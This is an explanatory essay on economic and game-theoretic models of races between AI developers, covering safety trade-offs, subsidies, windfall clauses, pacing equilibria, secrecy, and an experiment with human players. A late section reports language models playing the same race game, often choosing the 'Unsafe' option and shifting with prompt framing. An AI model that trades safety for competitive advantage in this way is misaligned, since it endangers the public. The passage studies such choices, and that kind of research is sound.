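### Does safety always cost speed?

Armstrong and colleagues assume that each unit of safety reduces a team's speed by one unit, so a team can never become safer and faster at once. The evidence from the real industry supports only a weaker claim. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), firms that invest heavily in reducing risk "may face competitive disadvantages". If each unit of safety reduced speed by only half a unit, the leader in the worked example would choose a safety of 0.4 instead of 0.2. Precautions that slow teams down less would therefore be worth having even if nobody became less competitive.

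The trade-off can also disappear. In the model in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), the safety tax can be high, low or negative. When it is negative, better performance and safety go together, as may happen when customers refuse to buy unsafe products. The paper's example is self-driving cars.

Developers in this model buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety, rather than being assigned a level of capability. Cheaper computing power lets them put more into both, so whether it makes them safer depends on how quickly safety gets harder as systems improve.

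Suppose performance and safety each grow with the square root of the computing power spent on them. If every 1% gain in performance reduces the odds of avoiding disaster by more than 1%, then raising the price of computing power makes identical developers safer. If the reduction is less than 1%, raising the price makes them less safe. The case for making computing power expensive therefore depends on the size of this reduction, which nobody has measured well for the most advanced systems.

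### Helping the careful developer

If competition reduces caution, one obvious response is to help the more cautious developer. Jensen and colleagues found that this works if the help is large enough, because a developer with a huge subsidy for computing power has nothing to fear from its rivals and can spend heavily on safety. This result assumes that the developer wants only to win, and doesn't also value getting powerful AI sooner.

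A modest subsidy to the more careful developer can do harm, because the rival sees its own chances shrinking and cuts corners to keep up, and the careful developer may not be able to make up for the extra risk. If the same subsidy goes to the less careful developer, that developer feels less pressure, and the careful one is reluctant to give up much safety in response. In many of the cases tested, when developers differed in how bad they thought a disaster would be, it was better to subsidise the one that feared it less.

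There is an exception when the less careful developer thinks safety is trivially easy and only the winner can cause a disaster. Subsidising its worried rival is then the better choice. Jensen and colleagues checked these findings by computer for many combinations of values but did not prove them, so the results are best read as warnings about a tempting policy. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain-language summary of the work, suggests that discounts for developers that pass a safety audit would probably do better than unconditional ones.

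### Sharing the prize

Since enmity does so much damage, another remedy is to make losing less painful. Under a windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, AI companies promise to give away a large share of any extremely large profits. The losers benefit too if they value the causes that receive the money, so winning matters less.

Bova and colleagues added such a clause to the 2013 model. With the same lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, suppose both companies would value a prize given entirely to good causes at 0.8, compared with 1 for keeping it. If the winner has to give away 83% of the prize, the effective enmity falls to 0.1, which equals the lead, and the leader can be fully safe and still win. Its expected payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.83, and the follower's rises from 0.1 to 0.75. The leader does better because it is certain to keep a sixth of the prize and see the rest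 go to causes it likes, whereas without the clause it has a one-in-five chance of keeping everything.

Companies have more reason to sign the clause when the race is more dangerous, because they gain more from making it safe. They often also have more reason to sign once they know their positions in the race. This makes an early promise more credible, because a company that learns it is ahead will usually still prefer the clause to having none. But a leader so far ahead that it would be fully safe anyway gains nothing by signing.

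The weak point is enforcement. Each company has to believe that the winner will pay, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might have enough power to disrupt the legal proceedings against it. Like the fish farmers' contract, their clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so one holdout can block it. The companies also have to value the causes the money would support. Otherwise, the clause would reduce the reward for winning without making defeat any easier to accept.

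### Why firms race for a prize they expect to regret

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms moves a larger share of them into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

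When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though each firm expects the arrival of AGI to do it more harm than good. Dropping out wouldn't protect a firm from a catastrophe caused by a rival, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. In its account of the research, UChicago Harris (2026) points out that this could explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the dangers of AI while investing billions of dollars in it, though their warnings could also be insincere.

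Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms exceeds the critical number. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer when it arrives, because firms put some of them into safety. Beyond the critical number, they make it riskier. Restricting computing power could therefore reduce risk in a race with many firms but increase it in a race with only a few. Armstrong and colleagues favoured encouraging teams to merge, partly because it would reduce the number of competitors.

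Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that a firm can sometimes gain by credibly committing itself to more safety, because its rivals respond by slowing down. In the worked example from the 2013 model, a leader that bound itself in advance to full safety would lose to a follower with a safety of just under 0.9. But it would expect about 0.45 from losing, compared with 0.2 from winning the reckless race, and the chance of disaster would fall from 80% to slightly over 10%. If the enmity were 0.9, the leader would do better to race, because it would expect about 0.11 from racing and 0.09 from committing to safety and losing.

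Even when the enmity is 0.5, the commitment only works if the leader cannot withdraw it. Once the follower has settled on a safety of just under 0.9, the leader can take the whole prize by reducing its own safety only slightly, to just under 1. The follower would expect this, so it would have no reason to slow down in the first place.

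## When rivals can watch and answer each other

Teams in the 2013 model choose their level of safety once, and the race ends before anyone can react. AI developers release several systems a year and watch one another closely, so a developer that speeds up can expect its rivals to do the same. That may deter it from speeding up, depending on how dangerous the race is and how quickly rivals notice.

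Economists studied similar contests long before AI, in the theory of patent races, where firms compete for an invention and only the winner profits. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) has each firm choose its research effort once, with no chance to change it later. Adding firms makes each one try less, because each has a smaller chance of winning, but total effort rises. *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985) lets firms respond to each other during the race. Working with Christopher Harris, Vickers showed that once one firm is far enough ahead, its rival usually gives up and the leader carries on as if it were alone. The lead required depends partly on how much each firm values the prize, how patient it is and how good it is at research. Vickers also extended a 1983 model by Drew Fudenberg and colleagues in which luck affects how fast firms complete each stage. Firms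 in that race compete hardest when they are close together and near the finish. None of these models includes the possibility of disaster, so the most harm a fast race can do in them is to waste money.

### A race against a safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh add a danger that both firms share. Each of the two firms picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a full race) and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with, rises at a fixed speed of less than 1. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The risk can grow as the leader moves further above the threshold, but it doesn't depend on how far behind the other firm is.

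Pacing here means both firms advance exactly as fast as the threshold. Each is tempted to go faster because its profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

Suppose the threshold rises by 0.5 a year. Each unit of capability raises a firm's own profits by about 35% (0.3 in logarithms) and lowers its rival's by about 18% (0.2 in logarithms). The firms discount the future at a rate of 0.2 a year, and the hazard is the same anywhere above the threshold. These numbers are only for illustration.

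If both firms race, their profits grow at 0.3 – 0.2 = 0.1 a year, and if both pace, they grow at half that rate. For a firm whose profits start at 1 a year,

value of pacing together = 1 ÷ (0.2 – 0.05) = 6.67

value of racing together = 1 ÷ (0.2 – 0.1 + hazard).

| Hazard above the threshold | Pacing together | Racing together | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 6.67 | 7.69 | Racing only |
| 0.10 | 6.67 | 5.00 | Racing and pacing |
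| 0.20 | 6.67 | 3.33 | Pacing only |

The equilibria change at hazards of 0.05 and 0.15. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas for these cutoffs are (1 – *g*)(α – β) and (1 – *g*)α, where *g* is the speed of the threshold, α is the effect of a firm's own capability, and β is the effect of its rival's capability.

Both cutoffs come from the same trade-off. A firm that paces for two years instead of racing ends up one unit of capability lower, but it may avoid two years of hazard. If it paces alone, its log profits fall by 0.3. If its rival paces too, they fall by only 0.1, because the rival's slower progress offsets the other 0.2. Pacing together is therefore worthwhile if two years of hazard add up to more than 0.1, while pacing alone can be worthwhile only if they add up to more than 0.3.

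At a hazard of 0.03, two years add up to 0.06, so pacing isn't worth it even if both firms do it. Racing guarantees each firm at least 7.69, since a slower rival would only increase its profits, so no threat or promise can keep both firms pacing. The firms are happy with this, as in Deadlock, but over 20 years of racing the chance of disaster is about 45%. They accept this risk because a dollar of profit 20 years away is worth less than 2 cents to them, and because Fudenberg and Koh assume that they ignore everybody else's losses.

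At a hazard of 0.10, two years add up to 0.2, which is more than a firm loses by pacing together with its rival but less than it loses by pacing alone. This is the stag hunt again, played over time. Both firms would rather pace together than race, and a simple threat can hold them to it. Each paces as long as both always have, and races forever if either speeds up. If one firm speeds up and its rival notices at once, the firm that sped up gets 5.00 instead of 6.67. The threat is believable because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. For the same reason, if both firms are already racing, neither has a reason to stop on its own, even though both would prefer to stop together.

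Some heads of AI companies talk as if they were in this position. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper on a related model, quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. These remarks didn't commit either man to anything, so they are weak evidence of what either company would do.

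At a hazard of 0.20 a year, or 0.4 over two years, a leader at the threshold will hold back for a while even if its rival never does, because the safe time is worth more to it than the lead it loses. It is therefore no longer an equilibrium for both firms to race. In the pacing equilibrium, the follower races until it draws level and then paces too, so the leader loses its lead but doesn't fall behind.

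### Slowing down too late

Pacing also has to start in time. If two evenly matched firms are already above the threshold, they have to pause until safety catches up, and the hazard continues while they wait. At a hazard of 0.10, the formulas imply that the firms will pause only if safety will catch up within about 2.3 years, since they do better to keep racing if it takes longer. At a hazard of 0.20, they will wait up to about four years.

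Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. If the threshold rose at 0.8 instead of 0.5, a firm would give up much less growth by pacing, so the cutoffs would fall to 0.02 and 0.06. Firms facing a hazard of 0.03 could then pace, and firms facing 0.10 would no longer both race.

Safety work that only makes it less dangerous to be above the threshold has the opposite effect. If it cut the hazard from 0.10 to 0.03, two firms that had been pacing safely would start to race, and eventually there would be a disaster. Stafford and colleagues found a similar perverse effect in their model. So it may matter whether a given amount of safety research lets developers go further safely or makes going too far less likely to be fatal.

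Firms can also cooperate in ways that leave the public worse off. Fudenberg and Koh show that at some intermediate hazards, including 0.06 in this example, two firms can take turns developing above the threshold. Both earn more than they would by pacing, but they run a risk that pacing would avoid.

### Why hidden models make pacing harder

So far we have assumed that each firm sees immediately when its rival speeds up. In practice, developers have unreleased models, so their rivals may see only the progress they had made months ago. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed delay before a firm deploys a new model. Until the firm deploys it, the rival can't see the model, and the model earns no profits and creates no risk.

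A firm that secretly races during the delay builds a lead. Once its rival finds out, both race at full speed, so the rival never closes the gap. A longer delay makes the lead larger. The table shows the value of secret racing at two levels of hazard, calculated from Fudenberg and Koh's formula. Pacing is always worth 6.67.

| Delay before the rival sees | Secret racing at a hazard of 0.06 | Secret racing at a hazard of 0.10 |
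|---|---|---|
| None | 6.25 | 5.00 |
| 6 months | 6.56 | 5.24 |
| 1 year | 6.86 | 5.48 |
| 5 years | 8.95 | 6.97 |

At a hazard of 0.10, pacing survives a delay of up to about four years, but at 0.06 the limit is about eight months. Pacing fails with any delay if the hazard is below the lower cutoff of 0.05, and can survive any delay if it is above the upper cutoff of 0.15. Secrecy therefore matters most when firms think the danger is only just large enough to justify pacing.

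Since both firms prefer pacing in these cases, each can gain by letting the other see its internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could do this through an outside evaluator working inside the company, such as METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Their model may understate the value of early detection, because it assumes that an AI system can't do harm before its developer deploys it.

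### When faster detection backfires

*Racing to Ruin* assumes that a firm that stops can never start again, and that only pushing the frontier forward creates danger. If firms see each other perfectly, and each knows that the other is rational, the race stops at or before a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see it and stop too. If firms learn of each other's decisions slowly, the rival may continue long after the first firm has stopped, so stopping first becomes too risky. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, once the average delay exceeds 15 units of time, both firms can rationally race until disaster strikes.

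Faster detection isn't always better, though, if firms doubt that their rivals would ever stop. In the same example, suppose each firm sees only a 10% chance that its rival would be willing to stop. With an average delay of 2 units, both could still stop immediately. With a delay of 1.25, they couldn't, because each firm would rather keep going until it hears that the other has stopped, knowing it would hear soon. If both wait, neither stops. Once the delay falls below about 0.83, a willing rival would follow quickly enough to make stopping first worth the gamble. Two willing firms are then no longer certain to race until disaster strikes, but they still might, and the risk shrinks only as they come to trust each other more.

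The example shows that a modest improvement in monitoring could make things worse by encouraging everyone to wait for proof. Its exact figures mean little, because it assumes a hazard so high that disaster arrives after one unit of time on average.

### Does information make a race safer?

These results seem to conflict with the 2013 model, in which public knowledge of capabilities often made a race more dangerous. But a team in that model learns how close its rival is, and nobody can respond if it then cuts safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm learns whether its rival is speeding up or has stopped, and it still has time to respond. A firm may therefore hold back because it expects its rival to respond. *Racing to Ruin* points out that Fudenberg and Koh's questions about observation don't arise in the 2013 model because its race is static.

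The same disclosure can have both effects. A series of test scores shows both how close a rival is and how fast it is moving. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much of the race is left. The race in Fudenberg and Koh's models never ends, so each firm always has future profits to lose. A developer that expected to win permanently within six months would have little to fear from retaliation and would mostly care about how close its rival was. Openness should therefore do more good early in a race than near the end.

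An inspector might be able to confirm that a developer was keeping to an agreed pace without publishing how capable its models were. Rivals would then know whether they needed to respond, but wouldn't learn that they were only slightly behind.

### How much would a common rule achieve?

Fudenberg and Koh show when pacing can last, but they don't estimate how much slower or safer it would make AI development. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan works through a scenario with three developers. The most important inputs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts. None of the inputs are estimates of how fast AI will progress or how likely a catastrophe is.

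The scenario covers a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of the three developers divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers, and keeps the same division throughout. Safety research gets 5%. A catastrophe caused by any developer wipes out all three. If they avoid a catastrophe, a developer that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, which is half of the total value at stake.

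The model takes as inputs that racing developers put 50% of their computing power into capability research, finish in 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. It calculates that a common rule designed to maximise the developers' joint payoff would stretch the takeoff to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to 5.8%. If every developer also had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, the chance of catastrophe under a common rule would be 4.1%.

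This common rule nearly halts capability research. Developers can use only 0.06% of their computing power for it, and they finish within six years only because total computing power doubles every six months. Milder rules achieve much less. A rule that could delay the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months would still leave a 47% chance of catastrophe.

### What makes the developers race

Gan asks how much a month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard over the whole takeoff before developers will accept it. Under a shared rule, waiting only delays profits, so a reduction of 0.25% is enough. A racing developer requires 8.3%, 33 times as much.

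Part of the difference is an externality. Each developer bears only a third of the hazard its own speed creates, which triples the required reduction to 0.75%. The other 7.5% comes from the contest for the prize, because a developer that waits alone is less likely to win.

Nobody has measured that 7.5%. Gan assumed that racing developers would put half their computing power into research, worked out what a month of delay would be worth at that speed, and set the effect of a lead high enough to explain why they wouldn't accept the delay. With that setting, a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. This shows how much a lead would have to matter for the assumed race to make sense, but it isn't evidence that a lead matters that much.

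The table shows what happens when each force operates with and without the other.

| What drives the race | Computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Contest and externality | 50% | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 33% |
| Externality only | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 6% |

The share of the danger that comes from the contest depends on whether the contest or the externality is removed first. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. Removing the externality first cuts the risk to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the harm acts as if every benefit of speed were three times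 as large, including its better chance of winning the prize.

Neither force alone produces anything like the full race, so weakening either one would help a great deal in this scenario.

If adding a developer doesn't by itself increase the total hazard, each developer races harder as their number grows, unlike in Loury's patent race. Two developers would put 11% of their computing power into capability research, three would put in 50%, and four would put in 95%, the most the model allows. If each new developer adds its own hazard, each may do less research, but the overall risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

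### One careful developer among three

If only one of the three developers adopts the common rule's 0.06%, its rivals slow down from 50% to 35%, because with one competitor effectively out of contention they gain slightly less from extra speed. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three. If one developer alone cuts research to 5% or 10%, the reduction is also less than a third of what it would be if all three did so.

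By the model's formulas, the careful developer's chance of winning the prize falls from one in three to about 1%. But its expected payoff falls by only about a fifth, because a catastrophe is less likely and it keeps the rest of its business. Its faster rivals become safer, and each one's expected payoff more than doubles.

The rivals' slight slowdown also depends on the size of the prize. If the prize were smaller relative to the rest of a developer's value, rivals would respond to a little unilateral restraint by speeding up.

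Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to follow the common rule wouldn't hold, because each developer would gain by breaking it. But developers in this model set their research once for the whole takeoff, so none can respond to a broken pledge. If they all followed the rule, each would expect more than three times what it gets from racing. Fudenberg and Koh's work suggests that a gain of that size might be enough to sustain a pledge if developers could detect cheating quickly. So Gan's result is better evidence against unmonitored pledges than against pledges in general.

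Requiring more safety research without restricting speed also has a limited effect. If all three developers had to spend 25% of their computing power on safety, they would raise capability research to the remaining 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6%. Gan therefore expects that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits, will not slow the race.

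### Publishing everything

In the model, one way to reach the speed of the common rule without limiting anyone's research is for every developer to publish its capability findings immediately. This would remove both reasons for racing. Developers would all advance together, so nobody could get ahead. Each developer's research would also make its rivals' models more dangerous as well as its own, and the developer would bear all the hazard it added instead of a third.

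Sharing the leader's methods with rivals goes much further than letting them see how capable its model is. A follower that learns it is slightly behind may take risks to catch up, but it no longer needs to once it has those methods.

Gan treats this as an ideal that real open-source releases don't reach. A developer that delays publication keeps a head start until it publishes, and one that keeps some research private has a reason to race on that research. The model leaves out that foreign rivals can use the published findings too. Its definition of catastrophe covers AI pursuing goals that the developers didn't intend, but not the harm that people might do with powerful methods available to everyone.

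### Where the numbers break down

The calibration fails if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, because no strength of contest then makes developers settle on 50% research. The same total risk falls within fewer months, so finishing quickly avoids more of the danger. A developer whose rivals chose 50% would do better to almost stop or to go as fast as possible. If the contest stays as strong as in the baseline, all three developers go as fast as possible. This is a serious limitation, because the median forecasts Gan cites from the AI Futures Project for this stretch of progress range from 9 to 18 months.

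How much of the gap between racing and a common rule each force explains also depends on how dangerous racing is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, removing the contest before the externality closes 69% of the gap, and removing it after the externality closes 20%. On average, the contest explains 44% of the gap, less than the externality does. The gap also shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

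The calibration fails if the risk from a takeoff at full speed is below about 11.8%, because developers would then race at least as fast as Gan assumes even with no prize for arriving first. Each would bear only a third of the danger it created. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10% for the risk from AI, but those estimates aren't specifically for a takeoff at full speed, which should be more dangerous, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

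## How falling behind changes behaviour

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models work out how their rivals will respond before they choose a speed. But competition could make an industry less safe through selection, even if nobody in it thought that far ahead. Careless developers could replace careful ones, as the foraging rats replaced the artists on Alexander's island.

Evolutionary game theory studies populations whose members follow simple strategies instead of calculating their best move. A strategy that earns more becomes more common, because others imitate it or the players who use it last longer. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses this theory to work out when carelessness spreads among AI developers.

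### When carelessness spreads

In their model, players race in pairs. A SAFE player spends *c* on precautions each round and needs *W* rounds to finish. An UNSAFE player spends nothing, moves *s* times as fast, and finishes in *W*/*s* rounds. Whoever finishes first takes a prize *B*, and players who finish together share it. Each round, they also sell products in a market worth *b*, which they split in proportion to their speed. An UNSAFE player has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The table gives the average payoff per round to the player named on the left.

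| | Against SAFE | Against UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | *B*/(2*W*) + *b*/2 – *c* | *b*/(*s* + 1) – *c* |
| UNSAFE | (1 – *p*) × (*sB*/*W* + *sb*/(*s* + 1)) | (1 – *p*) × (*sB*/(2*W*) + *b*/2) |

In a short race, the prize is so large that only the terms containing *B* matter. Two SAFE players then do better than two UNSAFE ones if 1/2 is greater than (1 – *p*) × *s*/2, which means

*p* > 1 – 1/*s*.

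Safety may still fail to spread. Imagine a population split evenly between the two strategies. A SAFE player gets half the prize when it meets another SAFE player and nothing when it meets an UNSAFE one. An UNSAFE player that avoids a setback gets the whole prize from a SAFE rival and half from an UNSAFE one, and it gets them *s* times as fast. SAFE earns more on average, and is the likelier strategy to take over, if 1/2 is greater than (1 – *p*) × 3*s*/2, which means

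*p* > 1 – 1/(3*s*).

If carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the two risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. When the risk is between them, all the players would be better off careful, but the population becomes careless. The next table shows this at four levels of risk, on a scale where 100 is the whole prize averaged over the *W* rounds of a safe race.

| Risk of losing everything | Both SAFE | UNSAFE against SAFE | SAFE against UNSAFE | Both UNSAFE | Strategy that tends to spread |
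|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 120 | 0 | 60 | UNSAFE, and players gain |
| 60% | 50 | 60 | 0 | 30 | UNSAFE, and players lose |
| 70% | 50 | 45 | 0 | 22.5 | UNSAFE, and players lose |
| 90% | 50 | 15 | 0 | 7.5 | SAFE, and players gain |

The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma at 60% and a stag hunt at 70%. In a stag hunt, trust could keep both developers careful, but selection doesn't depend on trust. Players copy whoever is doing well, and at 70% the UNSAFE players do better unless more than about 82% of the population is already SAFE.

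The lower threshold depends on the model's averaging of payoffs per round, which makes a prize that arrives in two-thirds of the time count for 1.5 times as much. If the prize were worth the same whenever it came, two SAFE players would do better than two careless ones at any level of risk, and safety would tend to spread when the risk was above 67%. So carelessness can benefit all the players in the model only because early arrival has a value of its own, much as it does for Andreessen.

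With more competitors, the risk has to be higher before safety tends to spread. It must exceed 88% with three developers in each race and 94% with five, while the lower threshold stays at 33%. A larger group is more likely to include at least one careless developer, who takes the prize from all the careful ones.

### Why copying a rival works only in a long race

Han and colleagues also tried a strategy that starts SAFE and then copies its rival's last move. In a short race, this does no better than always playing SAFE, because a careless rival is ahead after one round and matching its speed afterwards never closes the gap. Threatening to speed up can work in Fudenberg and Koh's endless race, but in the short race a developer that falls behind by one round loses the whole prize.

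In a long race, product income outweighs the prize, so a copying player loses only a little before it responds. Suppose the market is worth 4 a round and precautions cost 1. Copying players then tend to displace careless ones once the risk exceeds 25%, although the players would earn more if they were all careless until the risk reaches 50%. Because caution lowers the players' earnings when the risk is between 25% and 50%, Han and colleagues suggest that regulators should encourage risk-taking in that range. Their suggestion considers only the developers' payoffs, and the public might want the extra caution.

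In the model, a player that chooses UNSAFE can also be caught, in which case it earns no product income that round. This risk discourages unsafe play in a long race but doesn't change either threshold in a short one, because one round's income is tiny compared with the prize. A fine based on current sales would presumably have as little effect on a developer that expected to win the race soon.

The leading AI developers' revenues are consistent with a long race, but a company that expected recursive self-improvement to decide it soon would act as if the race were short.

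### When only the careless player suffers

A setback in this model harms only the player that took the risk, whereas a disaster in the 2013 model leaves every team with nothing. Private risk makes selection partly self-correcting, because careless players that fail are no longer worth copying, and if they fail often enough, careful players take over. If a disaster struck everyone, careful players would fail alongside careless ones, and nobody could tell from the results which strategy was better. A bad enough disaster would also rule out any later race.

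Han and colleagues tested a version in which an UNSAFE player's setback also wipes out its SAFE rival's earnings. The thresholds for a short race don't change, because the SAFE rival has already lost the prize and has almost nothing left to lose. In the long race described above, the risk at which copying players start to prevail rises from 25% to 50%, so sharing the damage removes some of the advantage of being careful. But these tests cover only a disaster that destroys the players' earnings from the race, and a careful developer whose staff and customers were also in danger would have more to lose.

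Selection also works best with many players and many races. The populations in these calculations have 100 players, and the results are averages over a great many races. The three leading AI developers may run only one race that matters. In a group that small, one founder's convictions or a lucky breakthrough could easily outweigh the average advantage of being careless.

### Penalties, rewards and unequal rivals

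Careful players could also try to change who wins. A follow-up paper, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), lets SAFE players slow down a careless rival by giving up the same amount of speed themselves. A company might do this by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate. If the penalty is severe enough to stop the rival, it stops the SAFE player too, and neither wins the prize. But SAFE players still race each other at full speed, so safety tends to spread whenever the risk is above 33%, rather than only above 78%.

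The penalty fully closes the gap between the behaviour that is good for the players and the behaviour that spreads, but only if a careful company will give up its own chance of winning to stop a careless one. Penalties can also hold back useful innovation where the risk is low. Han and colleagues found that rewards avoid this problem. In their model, SAFE players reward each other with extra speed, which could represent sharing knowledge or staff.

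In the original model, any player can meet any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead places players on networks where each competes only with its neighbours. When everyone has the same number of neighbours, as on a square grid, the results barely change. But when a few players have many rivals and most have few, carelessness becomes much less common in both short and long races. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators might then be able to influence a whole industry through a minority of its companies. This is encouraging for the wider AI industry, which has a few big suppliers and many small firms, but less so for the three leaders, which all compete directly with one another.

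### A race for two pounds

These models assume that players copy success. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested what people actually do in a version of the same race. The researchers recruited 471 people online, 340 of whom finished. Each played a company racing against one other participant. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps.

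In each round, two players who both chose Safe earned 1 unit each, and two who both chose Unsafe earned 2 each. If one chose Safe and the other Unsafe, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2. The winner, but not the loser, then risked a setback in which it would lose everything, including what it had earned during the race. The probability of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that had been Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version.

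From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they weren't. The researchers also expected people's choices in a gambling task to predict how they raced, but found no relationship.

The researchers added the 10% version later. Its players chose Unsafe significantly more often than those in the other two versions. However, South Africans made up 69% of the players analysed in the 10% version and 23% in the 60% version, so the difference in behaviour may not be due to the risk alone.

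In *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026), a selection model of this race, at its main setting, predicts far more extreme behaviour than people showed, with Unsafe play of 99%, 98% and 2% at the three levels of risk. The model fits people's behaviour best when selection is weak, meaning that success and imitation are only weakly linked. At the best-fitting setting, a player who earns 50 units less than another copies that player 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

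### Did falling behind matter?

The researchers looked for other patterns after their predictions failed, so these findings need confirmation. The clearest pattern was that players tended to copy their opponents. Among players who had just chosen Safe in a level race, seeing the opponent choose Unsafe raised a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%. In the type of statistical model the researchers had specified in advance, it rose only to about 57%, and chance could plausibly explain the increase (p = 0.057).

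The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind would raise a player's chance of choosing Unsafe from, for example, 50% to about 57%. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is no longer significant when the analysis leaves out each player's opening move (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, with those further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. When the analysis assumes position has the same effect in every situation, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, though that could also be chance.

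Choosing Unsafe puts a player ahead, which is part of why it is hard to tell how falling behind changes behaviour. Pham and colleagues calculated that winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. People who like speed therefore tend to be in front, which can hide any extra risk-taking by those behind. The experiment can't separate the effect of being behind from players' liking for speed because the researchers didn't assign positions.

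The rules also made losing safer than it would be in a race where a disaster harmed every developer, including the one in second place. If the maximum risk is 90% and the opponent always chooses Unsafe, a player who does the same ties for first place and has an expected payoff of 6.8 units after allowing for the risk. A player who chooses Safe once and then copies the opponent stays half a step behind, never faces the setback, and has an expected payoff of 16.6 units.

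Choosing Safe in every round is still a poor strategy at 90%. In a nine-round race against an opponent who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe move wins the prize with only a 10% risk of a setback. As in the 2013 model, a small cut in safety can be enough to take the lead.

### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues ran the same race with seven language models, each playing against copies of itself, and compared the first five rounds with the human results. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. Humans chose it 56% of the time, and three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

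The models also varied much less from one race to the next than people did from one another. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play. Human players used all eleven, but GPT-5-nano used just three in 95% of cases, and Claude Opus 5 used only two.

Some models responded strongly to risk. Gemini 3 Flash chose Unsafe every time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 54% of the time when it was 90%. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe at 10% and almost never did at 90%, which is also how two players would maximise their combined earnings. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe between 12% and 15% of the time, whatever the maximum risk.

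Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using only the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of players, although the payoffs and prompt lengths also changed with group size.

In these larger races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was last (33%) than when it was leading (20%). When the prompt described the company's executive as more willing to take risks, the model instead chose Unsafe more often when leading. Across the models tested, changing that description from the most cautious to the most daring raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. The models' choices may therefore depend more on the prompt than on the race.

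It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model outside the seven, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Even if the larger models did much better, their choices would be weak evidence of how company boards would act. Those choices would matter more if developers let such models decide how fast to go.

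### From a £2 prize to a boardroom

The human players are closer to a board, but not very close. They spent about 20 minutes on the whole study for a fixed £2 and a bonus of at most £5. Each decided alone, saw everything the opponent had done, and knew the exact odds of a setback. A board deciding whether to delay a model doesn't know precisely what its rivals have done or how likely a setback is, and it has to answer to investors and staff. Larger stakes might also make board members more careful, or more afraid of losing.

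Also, a setback in the experiment hurt only the winner, so the results don't show whether someone would endanger the public to get ahead.

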